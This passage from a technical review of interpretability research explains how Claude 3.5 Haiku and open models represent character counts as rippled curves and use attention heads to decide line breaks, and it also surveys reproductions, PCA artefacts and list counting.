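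Suppose only features 4 and 5 are active over some stretch of the line. At the start of the stretch, $f_4 = 1$ and $f_5 = 0$, so the sum is $\mathbf d_4$. At the end, $f_4 = 0$ and $f_5 = 1$, so the sum is $\mathbf d_5$. If the activations in between follow $f_4 = \cos\theta$ and $f_5 = \sin\theta$, the vector moves along an arc from one direction to the other. Feature 6 then replaces feature 5 in the same way, and so on. Reconstructing the 150 means from the ten features gives nearly the original curve, with slight kinks near the feature directions.

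The curve is the simpler description when a later part of the model acts on all counts in the same way. Rotating the whole curve is one operation, but describing that rotation in terms of features takes a large table of which feature affects which. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax". But researchers can draw the curve only once they know which variable to average the activations by.

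Gurnee and colleagues found very similar receptive fields in dictionaries of different sizes, which suggests that the number ten isn't arbitrary, even though a larger dictionary could have cut the curve into smaller pieces. There was some splitting between roughly 20 and 45 characters, where three features were active. One responded at all line widths, one responded more strongly on wide lines, and one responded more strongly near the end of the line. The character count therefore isn't perfectly separate from the line's width.

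### Where the ripples come from

The cosine similarity between two counts' vectors is high for neighbouring counts, negative for counts a moderate distance apart, and positive again for counts still further apart. This pattern appears as ripples in the curve. Gurnee and colleagues call it ringing, after the oscillation around a sharp peak in signal processing.

Ringing arises when vectors that would need many dimensions have to fit into a few. For the derivation, join the ends of the scale so that the counts lie on a circle, and let $t$ be the angle between two counts. Ideally, the similarity would be high near $t = 0$ and zero everywhere else. Any such symmetric function is a sum of cosines:

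$$f(t) = a_0 + 2a_1\cos t + 2a_2\cos 2t + 2a_3\cos 3t + \dots$$

The constant takes up one dimension, and every further frequency takes up two, one for a cosine and one for a sine. The best approximation in a limited number of dimensions (in the least-squares sense) keeps the terms with the largest coefficients. For a smooth peak, these are the lowest frequencies. For a very sharp peak, the first few coefficients are almost equal. With five dimensions, the model can keep three Fourier modes, namely the constant and the first two frequencies, which gives

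$$D(t) = 1 + 2\cos t + 2\cos 2t .$$

The following vectors of length one have exactly this pattern of similarity, divided by 5 so that it starts at 1:

$$\mathbf v(s) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}\,\big(1,\ \sqrt2\cos s,\ \sqrt2\sin s,\ \sqrt2\cos 2s,\ \sqrt2\sin 2s\big).$$

This follows from $\cos s\cos s' + \sin s\sin s' = \cos(s-s')$, applied once to each frequency.

| Angle between two counts | $D(t)$ | Cosine similarity |
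|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5 | 1 |
| 36° | 3.24 | 0.65 |
| 72° | 0 | 0 |
| 104.5° | −1.25 | −0.25 |
| 144° | 0 | 0 |
| 180° | 1 | 0.20 |

The similarity is positive, then negative, then positive again. Higher frequencies would have cancelled these ripples, but the space has too few dimensions to include them. The ripples are also higher when the peak is sharper. With weights of 0.8 and 0.4 for the two frequencies instead of 1 and 1, the ripples reach only −0.06 and +0.06. In Haiku, the peak gets sharper and the ripples get higher over the first four layers, as expected from the derivation.

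Attraction and repulsion between points can also produce ripples, with no need to compute a Fourier series. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve. In three dimensions, they formed a shape like the seam of a baseball.

Unlike the circular model, the real curve has two ends, because a count of 1 is not a neighbour of 150. Because of dilation, the similarity of two counts also depends on their size as well as their difference, whereas $D(t)$ treats 10 and 15 like 130 and 135. Gurnee and colleagues still found that Fourier components explained at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible. They call rippled curves optimal, meaning that the curves best reproduce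 a similarity pattern that they chose rather than derived from the line-breaking task.

In the Fourier model, rotating each circle by a suitable angle moves every count one step along the curve, so a single linear map can shift all counts together. The simulated curves generally lack this property, but Haiku's curve has it, and Haiku's attention heads use it to compare the count with the line width.

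### Other codes for numbers and order

Researchers also describe the numbers in addition problems as lying on a helix (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*). The resemblance to the count manifold is partly misleading. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) build on this work and read numbers from Llama-3.1-8B using circles with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 20. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 3 and 13 share a position, which is useful for working out a last digit. On the circle with period 2, neighbouring numbers are at opposite points. A count manifold has to make neighbouring numbers similar, and the shared last digit of 3 and 13 is of little use for that.

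Modell and colleagues offer a more general account, which Gurnee and colleagues consider perhaps the most relevant earlier work. They propose that cosine similarity between a model's vectors reflects distance along an underlying manifold. Their examples include colours ordered by hue, dates of the year and years of the twentieth century, all of which form rippled curves. If they are right, we should expect rippled curves for many continuous variables, so finding one isn't evidence of a special counting mechanism.

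Some ordered concepts seem to have a straighter representation. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) describes how small transformers arrange items by rank along a line, and looks for similar lines in a pretrained language model. It finds one for each of three ordered concepts, but in separate subspaces, so the model doesn't seem to have one general direction for order. Two of its tests are a linear probe and the correlation of rank with the best of the top three principal components. A helix with one steadily rising axis could also pass both, so these two tests don't rule out a curve.

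In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) tested how far the findings from Haiku extend. They studied two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B, examining bracket nesting depth, code indentation, table row and column, and the order of magnitude of numbers. For bracket depth and table columns, a single component accounted for over 90% of the variance between means at middle to late layers. Indentation needed two or three components, and numeric magnitude needed four or five. The means for magnitude showed no clear order, and none of its leading features rose or fell steadily with the number.

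Bassi and Tomar interpret the bracket result as a replication of the curve in Haiku, but their similarity matrix suggests that a single outlier could explain it. In Gemma-2-2B, depth 0 has its own direction, while depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. One outlier among otherwise identical means is enough to put all the variance into one component, even without a curve. Their probes also got bracket depth right only 53% to 57% of the time on new tokens, after scoring at least 99% in training. They propose that clean one-dimensional curves appear when a token's identity reveals the variable. Character counting is a counterexample, since the count depends on all the earlier tokens on the line.

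### Reproductions on open models

Anthropic doesn't publish Haiku's weights, so other researchers can only check the result on other models. Two reports from early 2026 describe attempts to do this, but Viacheslav Sinii worked on both, so they aren't independent.

*Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (Sinii, 2026) plots the curve of mean vectors in Llama-3.1-8B along the first six components. The paper is an unfinished draft. Its introduction contains a claim that the result differs from Anthropic's, but the three points that follow are placeholder text. The paper reports no probe scores, features or interventions, so it is evidence only that an ordered curve appears in the plots for one model.

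T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), a web report with public code, uses 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. It fits a regression probe at each layer to find where the character count is easiest to read, then applies PCA to the mean activations for each count at the best layer to show how they are arranged.

| Model | Best layer | Probe $R^2$ | Variance in three components | Line breaks predicted correctly |
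|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 | 94% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97% | – |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.74 | 95% | 36% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 | 97% | 64% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98% | 64–75% (model family) |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 79% | 12–20% (model family) |

The models that predict line breaks well mostly have smooth, ordered curves. T-Tech also recovered the tiling in Llama, Gemma-2 and GPT-2, where the 20 features that varied most with position peaked at counts spread over nearly the whole line. One Llama feature, for instance, peaked near 62 characters. Projecting the means onto the span of the selected features left the curve almost unchanged in Llama and Gemma-2, but the match was worse in GPT-2.

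Unlike in Haiku, the best layer was never among the first two, and three components usually held as much of the variance as six did in Haiku. The representation also seems much less precise. If the counts are spread evenly from 1 to 150, Llama's $R^2$ corresponds to a typical error of about 20 characters, compared with 5 in Haiku. Part of this gap may come from the probe, which fits a straight line. Gemma-3-4B has the largest share of variance in three components but the second-worst probe score, so a compact set of means doesn't guarantee that individual tokens contain a precise count.

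T-Tech changed no activations, so its results show only that the count can be decoded. It also didn't look for the attention heads that build or rotate the curve. Because all lines have the same width, the curve could represent the number of characters remaining instead of the count.

Todd and colleagues ran the missing intervention on Llama-3.1-8B. Their PCA closely matches T-Tech's, with three components capturing 96.8% of the variance at layer 5. Removing these three directions raised the average line-breaking error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random directions had little or no effect.

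They then tested whether a better curve would improve the model. They trained a small set of additional weights in the first six layers to move the mean vectors onto a perfect helix, without ever rewarding correct line breaks. For comparison, they repeated this training with other target shapes, and also trained the same weights in the ordinary way, on the text itself.

| Training target | Average error in characters |
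|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.5 |
| Perfect helix | 7.3 |
| The count itself, predicted along one direction | 7.9 |
| Circle without the rising axis | 8.2 |
| Evenly spaced line | 8.4 |
| The model's own curve, enlarged | 9.0 |
| Perfect helix in a random subspace | 10.6 |
| Ordinary training on the text | 4.6 |

The helix did best among the shapes, but a straight line achieved over 80% of the helix's improvement. This is good evidence that a clearer count helps the model, but rather weak evidence that the helix itself matters. The shape mattered more for arithmetic with months, where circles raised accuracy from 36% to 73% and evenly spaced lines raised it to about 60%.

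When Todd and colleagues copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell from 13.5 to 12.9. Training towards the helix had evidently changed other parts of the activations too, and most of the benefit came from those changes.

Dunefsky and colleagues found curves with ringing in a larger related model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The curves appear in the keys and queries of the countdown heads, for strings of 5 to 49 characters. They describe what these heads read from the residual stream, so they complement the averages in the smaller models.

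### Could the analysis produce the curve?

PCA can produce waves from data that contain none. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes these "phantom oscillations", which can arise whenever data vary smoothly along a continuum such as time. Each component has its own frequency, and the lower frequencies explain more variance. A count manifold shows much the same pattern. The derivation of the ripples explains why, because when counts lie on a circle and their similarity depends only on the distance between them, the principal components are sines and cosines.

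A random walk in a high-dimensional space, with one independent random step per character, has no structure except that neighbouring points are close. The $k$-th principal component of its 150 points is approximately a cosine with $k$ half-periods, and it holds about $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance. The first three components therefore hold 83% of the variance, and the first six hold 91%. Haiku's 95% in six components is only four points higher, which makes it less striking than it may first appear. Llama's 97% in three is further above the random walk, and GPT-2's 79% is below it.

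The apparent period of the helix is open to the same doubt. T-Tech measured the angle of each mean in the plane of the first two components and fitted a constant rate of rotation. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma-2, a full turn took about 155 characters, which T-Tech notes is close to the line width. For the random walk, the same fit gives a turn of about 180 characters, because PCA stretches its slowest waves over whatever range it receives. Todd and colleagues tested longer lines, up to 300 characters, and found no second turn in the three dimensions of their helix. In those dimensions, the ideal helix captured 69% of the variance of individual tokens for counts up to 150, but only 18% for counts from 20 to 300. So "helix" fairly describes how the curve looks over one line, but the shape is not evidence of a code that repeats every 155 characters. Refitting the curve on text wrapped at 80 and at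 300 characters would show whether the period follows the range.

Another artefact is known from neuroscience. *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (2014) considers neurons that all follow the same signal but whose recordings come from different sessions, with slightly different delays. To a first approximation,

$$z(t+\tau) \approx z(t) + \tau z'(t),$$

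so the delays add a component shaped like the signal's rate of change, although the original signal had only one dimension. This is less of a worry for language models. A researcher records all coordinates of an activation vector in the same run, so if some of them respond to the count earlier than others, the extra dimension is really there for later layers to use.

Averaging by count carries a different risk. As with mean substitution, the averages also include whatever else varies with the count, such as line width and token length (a token at a count of 3 can't have more than three characters). These factors may cause some of the curve's bends, especially near its ends. Bassi and Tomar add that the means can lie on a neat curve even if individual tokens are scattered far from it.

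Some of the evidence from Haiku doesn't depend on PCA, though. The feature directions also show ringing, and dictionary learning found them without any count labels. The rotation by attention heads is even harder to explain as an artefact, because it comes from the model's own weights.

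## How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters to break a line

The heads that rotate the count curve are part of a circuit that Gurnee and colleagues traced from the lengths of single tokens to the predicted line break. Their main example is a text about engineers choosing a metal, wrapped at 50 characters. The third line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which takes up 42 characters and leaves 8. The next word, "aluminum", needs 9 characters with the space before it and 10 with the full stop after it, so it must go on the next line. Haiku gives the line break a probability of 0.79.

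A second prompt has "atomic number 50" in the same place. The next word is then "tin", which takes only 5 characters, including the space before it and the full stop. Corresponding lines have the same length in both prompts, so a model that broke lines at a fixed count would make the same choice in both.

| Quantity | Before "aluminum" | Before "tin" | Where the model represents it |
|---|---|---|---|
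| Character count | 42 | 42 | from the first layers on |
| Line width | 50 | 50 | at the line-break tokens |
| Characters remaining | 8 | 8 | about a third of the way through the layers |
| Characters needed | 10 | 5 | late layers |
| Correct output | line break | "tin" | |

As in the Gettysburg example, the earlier lines don't determine the limit exactly. It could be anything from 49 to 52 characters, and at 52 "aluminum" and its full stop would just fit. So a probability of 0.79 doesn't necessarily mean the model counted imprecisely.

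To find out which activations go with which count, Gurnee and colleagues used prose they had rewrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. Each line ends at the last word boundary within the width, so most lines are a few characters short of it. At every width, Haiku predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line. It can't do this in the first line because nothing in the text indicates the width yet.

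### Adding up token lengths

Haiku's embedding table contains information about each token's length, which isn't given in the input. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embedding vectors of all tokens with the same number of characters, from 1 to 14. In the first three principal components, which capture 70% of the variance, the averages lie roughly on a circle that also curves up and down. Some features in layer 0, the first layer, are active on short, medium or long words, although some common tokens activate none of them.

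The attention heads in layer 0 have to turn these lengths into a sum, although they can only average. Gurnee and colleagues describe how one idealised head could do this. The head uses the last line break as an attention sink, a token that receives all the weight the head doesn't put elsewhere. Each token since the line break gets a fixed weight $\alpha$, so after $j$ tokens the line break has $1-\alpha j$ left. The line break's value vector is zero. All other value vectors point in the same direction $\mathbf u$, and their magnitudes are the token lengths $\ell_1, \ell_2, \dots$ The head's output is then proportional to the character count $c$:

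$$\alpha(\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_j)\,\mathbf u = \alpha c\,\mathbf u .$$

If each word is one token and $\alpha = 0.1$, the output has a magnitude of 0.7 after "element", 1.2 after "with", 1.9 after "atomic" and 2.6 after "number". These are a tenth of the character counts 7, 12, 19 and 26.

The steps between counts don't shrink here as they do when a start token serves as the reference and receives a weight of $1/(k+1)$. That weight came from a constant attention score. For the weights in this example, the line break's score has to exceed the other tokens' scores by

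$$\ln\frac{1-\alpha j}{\alpha},$$

which is 2.2 after one token and 0 after nine. The head must therefore give the line break a lower score the further away it is, and for this it needs information about position. After ten tokens, no weight is left for the line break and the head can't count any further.

Haiku's heads are less exact. Each head attends to the line break for the first $s$ tokens, then spreads its attention over a window of up to $r$ recent tokens, where $s$ and $r$ differ between heads. While a head attends only to the line break, the line can't have many tokens yet, so the head's output favours a count of about $s$ times the average token length (4 to 5 characters). Once it stops attending to the line break, the line has at least $s + r$ tokens, and the output favours a count of about $s + r$ times the average length. The head then adjusts this estimate up or down depending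 on whether the tokens in its window are longer or shorter than average.

The attention head L0H1 keeps attending to the line break for about four tokens. While it does, its output supports counts from 5 to 20 and lowers support for counts from 30 to 80. Once it no longer attends to the line break at all, its output defaults to a count of 40, which corresponds to about eight tokens of five characters each. Tokens with fewer than four characters shift the output towards counts from 10 to 35, and tokens with five or more shift it towards counts above 40. When the head attends partly to the line break and partly to other tokens, its output is a mixture of the two.

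L0H1 alone would be of little use on long lines, because its attention is much the same after 12 tokens as after 25. Other heads shift their attention away from the line break later and cover the later part of the line. The five most important heads in layer 0 together predict the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. If the counts are spread evenly from 1 to 150, these values correspond to typical errors of about 11 and 7.5 characters. The layer 1 heads use token lengths in a similar way, but they can also refine the estimate from layer 0.

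The division of labour also explains why the count lies on a curve. Each layer 0 head writes its output almost along a single direction. Suppose head A's output grows from 0 to 1 over the first 30 characters and then stays constant, while head B's grows from 0 to 1 between 30 and 60 characters. If the two directions are at right angles, the sum moves from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ and then to $(1,1)$. Each head's output stays on a straight line, but their sum turns a corner at 30 characters. If the two ranges overlap, the corner is rounded. With more heads, the curve can bend through more dimensions.

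This account of the heads comes mostly from their weights and attention patterns. Gurnee and colleagues left out the MLP blocks because attention heads affect the count representation four times as much. This simplification is reasonable, but the MLP blocks may still help make the final count more precise.

### Comparing the count with the width

The line-break tokens hold a separate count, the length in characters of the line that just ended. Haiku seems to compute it much as it computes the running count, but with a partly different set of heads. One reason may be that at a line break, the latest line break is the current token itself, so a head has to use the previous line break as the sink.

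At "called", the model has to compare a count of 42 with a width stored at an earlier line break. Some attention heads compare the two when they score that line break. The query comes from the current token and contains the count, and the key comes from the line break and contains the width. Gurnee and colleagues call these boundary heads because they respond when the line is nearly full.

A circle shows how such a head can work. Let each character correspond to 2 degrees, so that a count of 42 is at 84 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100 degrees. The score is the dot product of two vectors of length one, which is the cosine of the angle between them. Without any further change, the score would be highest when count and width are equal, which is too late to be a warning. But the head's query and key matrices can rotate the count curve by 16 degrees. This moves the count of 42 to 100 degrees,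 exactly where the width of 50 is. In general, for a count $i$ and a width $k$, the score is

$$\cos\big(2^\circ \times (k - i - 8)\big),$$

which is highest when 8 characters remain. The same rotation works for every width. For example, it also aligns a count of 82 with a width of 90.

The peak is very broad on a single circle because a difference of a few characters is only a small angle. Adding a second circle, with 6 degrees per character and a rotation of 48 degrees, makes the peak sharper.

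| Characters remaining | Score, 2° per character | Score, 6° per character | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.72 | −0.67 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

A single matrix can rotate both circles at once, so the head needs no extra step. The additional bends in Haiku's count curve serve the same purpose as the second circle.

Gurnee and colleagues tested for this rotation in the model's weights. They trained 150 probes for the character count and 150 for the line width, which gave one direction for each value. In the residual stream, each count's direction is most similar to the direction for the same width, but their cosine similarity is at most about 0.25. Multiplying the directions by a boundary head's query and key matrices raises the similarity to almost 1 and matches each count with a slightly larger width. The matrices of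 a random head in the same layer produce almost no pattern. The ripples in the count curve also appear in these scores, but the softmax keeps them from having much effect.

A count stored as a single number wouldn't allow this. If the query is the count $i$ and the key is the width $k$, each multiplied by some constant, the score is proportional to $i \times k$. For a count of 42, that product is 2,100 at a width of 50 and 6,300 at a width of 150, so the score is higher for the line that still has room for 108 characters. For a fixed width, the score always rises with the count, so it can't peak shortly before the end of the line.

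This argument has a gap, because a head can also use a constant coordinate. With the query $(i, 1)$ and the key $(1, -k)$, the score is $i - k$, which depends only on the characters remaining. It has no peak either, but the softmax could turn it into a threshold. To get a peak at $i = k$, the score could be

$$-(i-k)^2 = 2ik - i^2 - k^2 .$$

The head would then need both $i$ and $i^2$, so the count would lie on a parabola instead of a straight line. A one-dimensional count therefore rules out a peak, but not every way of detecting the end of a line of text. The stronger reason for a curve is that a straight line needs very long vectors to keep 150 counts apart.

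### Several heads with different offsets

A single head's score doesn't show which side of its peak the count is on. In the circle example, the score is the same with 4 characters remaining as with 12. A second head that peaks at 14 separates the two cases, since 12 is much closer to its peak than 4 is.

Haiku has several groups of about three boundary heads, in different layers, and the heads in a group rotate the curve by different amounts. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to stereoscopic vision. In the group they examined most closely, head 0 alone couldn't distinguish 5 characters remaining from 17. Its output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, head 1's when 10 to 20 remain, and head 2's when 5 to 15 remain. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but their sum follows a curve along which the numbers of remaining characters are evenly spaced. Two components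 capture 92% of the variance in the representation of characters remaining. The character count needs more, probably because it covers a much larger range.

After finding the first boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues predicted there had to be others, because a single head couldn't produce the curvature they saw in its output space. They then found the others, which is better evidence for their explanation than if they had come up with it after finding them.

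The rotation also works for separators other than a line break, such as a double line break or a vertical bar. One head can handle several formats because its query and key matrices determine how much attention a separator gets at a given distance, while its value vectors encode the type of separator.

### Comparing the remaining space with the next word

About a third of the way through the model, the output of the boundary heads activates features that represent the approaching end of the line. These features don't depend on the next word, so they respond the same way before "aluminum" as before "tin".

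The next word enters the computation much later. In the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt, the feature with the most influence on the output is a break predictor, which is active when the next word would make the line too long. Its two largest inputs are a feature that promotes "aluminum" as the next word and one that represents the approaching end of the line. The break predictor raises the score of the line break and lowers that of "aluminum". Other features make a line break less likely when the next word only just fits.

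Gurnee and colleagues also looked for a geometric description of this step. About 90% of the way through the model, they averaged the activations for each number of characters remaining and for each length of the next token, from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces and are only slightly curved. If we treat them as straight lines along two directions $\mathbf u$ and $\mathbf v$ at right angles, the combined vector is

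$$i\,\mathbf u + j\,\mathbf v$$

for $i$ characters remaining and a next token of length $j$. Its dot product with $\mathbf v - \mathbf u$ is $j - i$, so the line should break when the result is positive. With 8 characters left, "aluminum" and the space before it give $9 - 8 = 1$, and "tin" gives $4 - 8 = -4$. The boundary between the two outcomes is a plane, and a later layer needs only a single weighted sum to find out on which side of it a vector lies.

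If the model represented the next token's length and the number of characters left on the line along the same direction, it could read only their sum. It then couldn't distinguish a 4-character token with 8 characters left, which fits, from an 8-character token with 4 characters left, which doesn't.

On real text, the plane derived from these averages separates line breaks from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen position before a line break scores higher than a randomly chosen other position 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is good for a classifier that uses only three dimensions, but it still makes many errors. If the scores in both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold halfway between the groups would misclassify about 17% of each. Some of the errors come from the researchers' labels, which use the length of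 the word that actually follows, while the model may have predicted a different one.

A more general solution would consider every possible next word. Suppose the model gave "aluminum" a probability of 70% and "tin" 30%, and only "tin" fit in the 8 characters left. The model could move the 70% to the line break and leave 30% for "tin". Gurnee and colleagues compared Haiku's predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without line breaks. The two sets of predictions were quite different, so the model doesn't seem to simply reassign the probability of the words that don't fit. Some break predictors lower the scores of all long tokens. This helps if the model is wrong about the next word, because any word that still goes on the line has to be short.

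The space left at the end of a line also helps predict the first word of the next one. If a line ends 8 characters early, the next word must have at least 8 letters, since a shorter one would have fit. Gurnee and colleagues found features at line breaks that represent how much room was left. After the third line of the aluminum prompt, for example, this information is enough to rule out "tin".

### Editing the count and the remaining space

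Gurnee and colleagues ablated the count subspace in a single early layer and measured the effect on the loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the actual next token. The loss rose sharply only where that token was a line break.

This is good evidence that the subspace matters for line breaking and for little else, but it doesn't show that later layers read a particular number from it. Mean substitution tests that more directly. In the aluminum prompt, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the count of 42 at "called" with other counts, and set the count at the previous word, "also", six characters lower than the new count.

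If the model uses the count as described, it should stop predicting a line break when the substituted count is low enough. "Aluminum" and its full stop fit on the line if the count is 40 or lower, so reducing the count by two characters should in principle be enough. Since the representation has a typical error of about 5 characters, the prediction is more likely to change gradually around this point than suddenly. Substituting the count changed the prediction, even when the substitution was limited to the six-dimensional count subspace.

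Gurnee and colleagues repeated both tests further along the circuit, using the two-dimensional subspace for the number of characters remaining. As before, removing it had a large effect only before line breaks. At the end of the aluminum prompt, substituting a different number of remaining characters changed the probability of a line break. The word and its full stop need ten characters, so the prediction should switch at ten.

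Changing the count shows that the early representation affects the output, and changing the remaining space shows that the model also uses the result of the comparison. A stricter test of the order of these steps would change the count while holding the remaining space at its original value. If the count acts only through the boundary heads, the prediction should stay the same. The substitutions were also made on only one prompt, whereas the ablations cover the dataset.

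### The "@@" test

Gurnee and colleagues also used the circuit to find inputs that disrupt it. They examined the counting heads in other kinds of text and found an exception in git diffs, which record changes to computer code. There, the string "@@" marks the header of a changed passage, and it makes sense to start a new count after it. Heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attend to "@@" instead.

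This suggested that "@@" might interfere with counting in text where it has no such meaning. Gurnee and colleagues inserted it into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads attended partly to "@@", and the model no longer predicted the line break as before.

An odd string in the middle of a sentence could disturb a model for many reasons, so the researchers compared "@@" with other strings by inserting 180 different pairs of characters in the same places. Half of these pairs were a single character repeated. Most pairs moderately lowered the probability of a line break from its original 0.79, but a line break usually remained the most likely token. Only a few pairs had a strong effect, and most of these also occur in code or as delimiters, such as ">>", "}}" and "||". Repeated characters were no more disruptive than other pairs. Pairs that drew more attention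 from the counting heads generally changed the line-break prediction more.

The comparison shows that not every inserted string has this effect. It is weaker evidence about how the effect arises, because a code delimiter may also lead the model to expect a different kind of text, which could change both the attention pattern and the prediction. The direction of the effect also needs an explanation. A head that starts counting at "@@" when it measures a previous line will underestimate the width, which should make a line break more likely. But boundary heads respond when the count is slightly below the width, so if the width estimate is far too small, the count may already be past that range. The attention patterns alone don't show whether the count or the width estimate is wrong.

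A second version of the test gives better evidence of a miscount. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to compare the lengths of two pieces of text, one of which contained "@@". The change in its answers suggests it counted only the text after "@@". When they made that text longer than the alternative, the model chose the alternative as the shorter one. The order of the answer options didn't affect the result. If code symbols just caused general confusion, we wouldn't expect the model's answers to depend on the length of the text after "@@".

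### Steps without an explanation

Gurnee and colleagues don't establish how Haiku combines the lengths of earlier lines into one width. It could use the longest line so far or an average that gives recent lines more weight. In the aluminum prompt, the longest complete line has 49 characters and the plain average is 48, so neither method gives exactly 50. The "8 characters remaining" is therefore the researchers' figure, and the model's own estimate may be slightly lower. If a document's line width dropped from 100 to 50 characters halfway through, the longest-line method would still give 100, while the weighted average would fall toward 50.

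The explanation also doesn't fully cover words of more than one token. The plane that separates line breaks from other tokens uses the length of the next token, but the whole word has to fit. Even "aluminum" poses a similar problem, because the full stop after it needs space too. With 9 characters left, the next token would fit but the full stop wouldn't, so the correct output would still be a line break. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the model has some additional mechanism for such cases that they haven't found.

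They also didn't study how the model deals with uncertainty in its count, or with several plausible next words of different lengths. A representation with an error of about 5 characters is too coarse to show whether a word runs one character over the limit, so the model should be less confident in such cases. It's unknown whether the model represents this uncertainty separately or only ends up with a less extreme probability. It's also unclear what the model should count when some characters don't appear on the page, such as the address in a Markdown link.

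### Evidence from other models

The complete circuit comes from one closed model, and the researchers who described it work for Anthropic, which developed the model. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Haiku from its API on February 19, 2026, according to *Model deprecations*, so outside researchers can no longer use that API even to check the model's answers to the "@@" prompts. Gurnee and colleagues also published attribution graphs of a line-breaking prompt for two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B, which other researchers can use as a starting point.

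The comparison step has the best support from another model, because the countdown heads that Dunefsky and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct work much like Haiku's boundary heads. In two of the three countdown heads, the query and key match best when the position is about equal to the target length, and the third head responds earlier. As in Haiku, the heads' outputs overlap and together cover the positions leading up to the end.

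They also tested where the model stores the target length. Their prompts contained two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, followed by a third that the model had to continue. They replaced the activations at the marks that close the first two strings with activations from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then ended the third string at roughly the shorter length, almost as accurately as if it had read the shorter strings. The closing marks therefore have the same role as the line breaks in Haiku. The study leaves the first and last steps of Haiku's circuit untested, because it doesn't examine how the heads in early layers add up token lengths, and random strings have no next word whose length the model must compare with the remaining space.

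*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that in Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model, the average activations for each character position form a smooth spiral only in layers 18 to 22. T-Tech had also found the count easiest to read at layer 18 in this model. In the early layers, the averages look more like a line on which the larger counts are squeezed together. Yet the paper finds that the count subspace has a stronger causal effect in layers 0 to 5 than in layers 18 to 22. Removing count-related neurons in those later layers reduces line-break accuracy only slightly. In Haiku, the clear curve and the strong causal effect both appear early, but in Gemma, a researcher who intervened where the curve is clearest would underestimate how much the model depends on the count.

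## Where the count sits when a model counts the items of a list

In line breaking, a model needs the running count at every word, because the line may end after any of them. When asked how many items in a list match a description, it needs only the total, at the point where it answers. It could still keep a running count as it reads the list, or it could record only whether each item matches, with attention heads counting the matches at the end of the prompt.

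### Predictions for patching

A running count can be chained, with each item adding to the previous item's count, or parallel, with attention heads computing each item's count directly from the matches so far. Under late gathering, the items have match decisions but no counts.

Suppose a researcher takes vectors from a list of six apples and puts them into a run on a list of five. The hypotheses predict these answers:

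| Change to the list of five | Chained counter | Parallel counts | Late gathering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last two items of the six replace the first two | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Last item of the six replaces the last item | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Count raised by 2 at every item | 7 | 7 | 5 |

In the first row, a chained counter starts from 6 and adds one for each of the three remaining items. With parallel counts, the counts at the remaining items still include the two apples at the start of the list, so the answer doesn't change. The other two rows assume that the model reads the total from the last item. If the model stores the same information in several places, editing one of them may change the answer by less than shown, or not at all.

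### Reading the count of a single item

Hasani and colleagues ran several such tests on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using lists of one to nine fruits. In one test, which put the list before the question, setting the activations for the whole list to zero lowered the probability of the correct number by 0.65 on average in Qwen2.5, while zeroing the question lowered it by 0.03. (The paper's main text gives 0.73 for the list, but its per-count figures suggest that the values for the text model and the vision model were swapped.) Any counting method would produce this result, since the items are in the list. Zeroing only the final item lowered the probability by 0.95. A running count predicts a wrong answer here, but so does late gathering, because one match is missing. To tell them apart, we would need to know whether the model then answered one less or something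 quite different, which the paper doesn't report.

Their main tool, CountScope, uses a short prompt with a placeholder item and a counting question. The researchers replace the placeholder's activations with those of an item from another list and read the model's answer. If the activations of the sixth apple in a list make the model answer 6, they contain that number in a form the model's later layers can use. A probe trained by researchers can't establish this. But CountScope doesn't show that the model uses the number this way when it processes the original list.

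The table gives the probability that Qwen2.5 answers with the item's place in the list. The last column is for the comma just before the item.

| Place in the list | Item, same fruit throughout | Item, all fruits different | Comma before the item, all fruits different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.94 |
| 9 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.90 |

When the fruits in a list are identical, each item encodes its own number, but when they differ, the readout mostly fails after the fifth item. Hasani and colleagues call this "slightly weaker alignment", which understates it. Yet Qwen2.5 gets the length of lists of different fruits right every time when the question comes first. The commas may explain why. From the second one on, each comma encodes the number of the item that follows it, so the last comma already encodes the total.

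### Commas as counters

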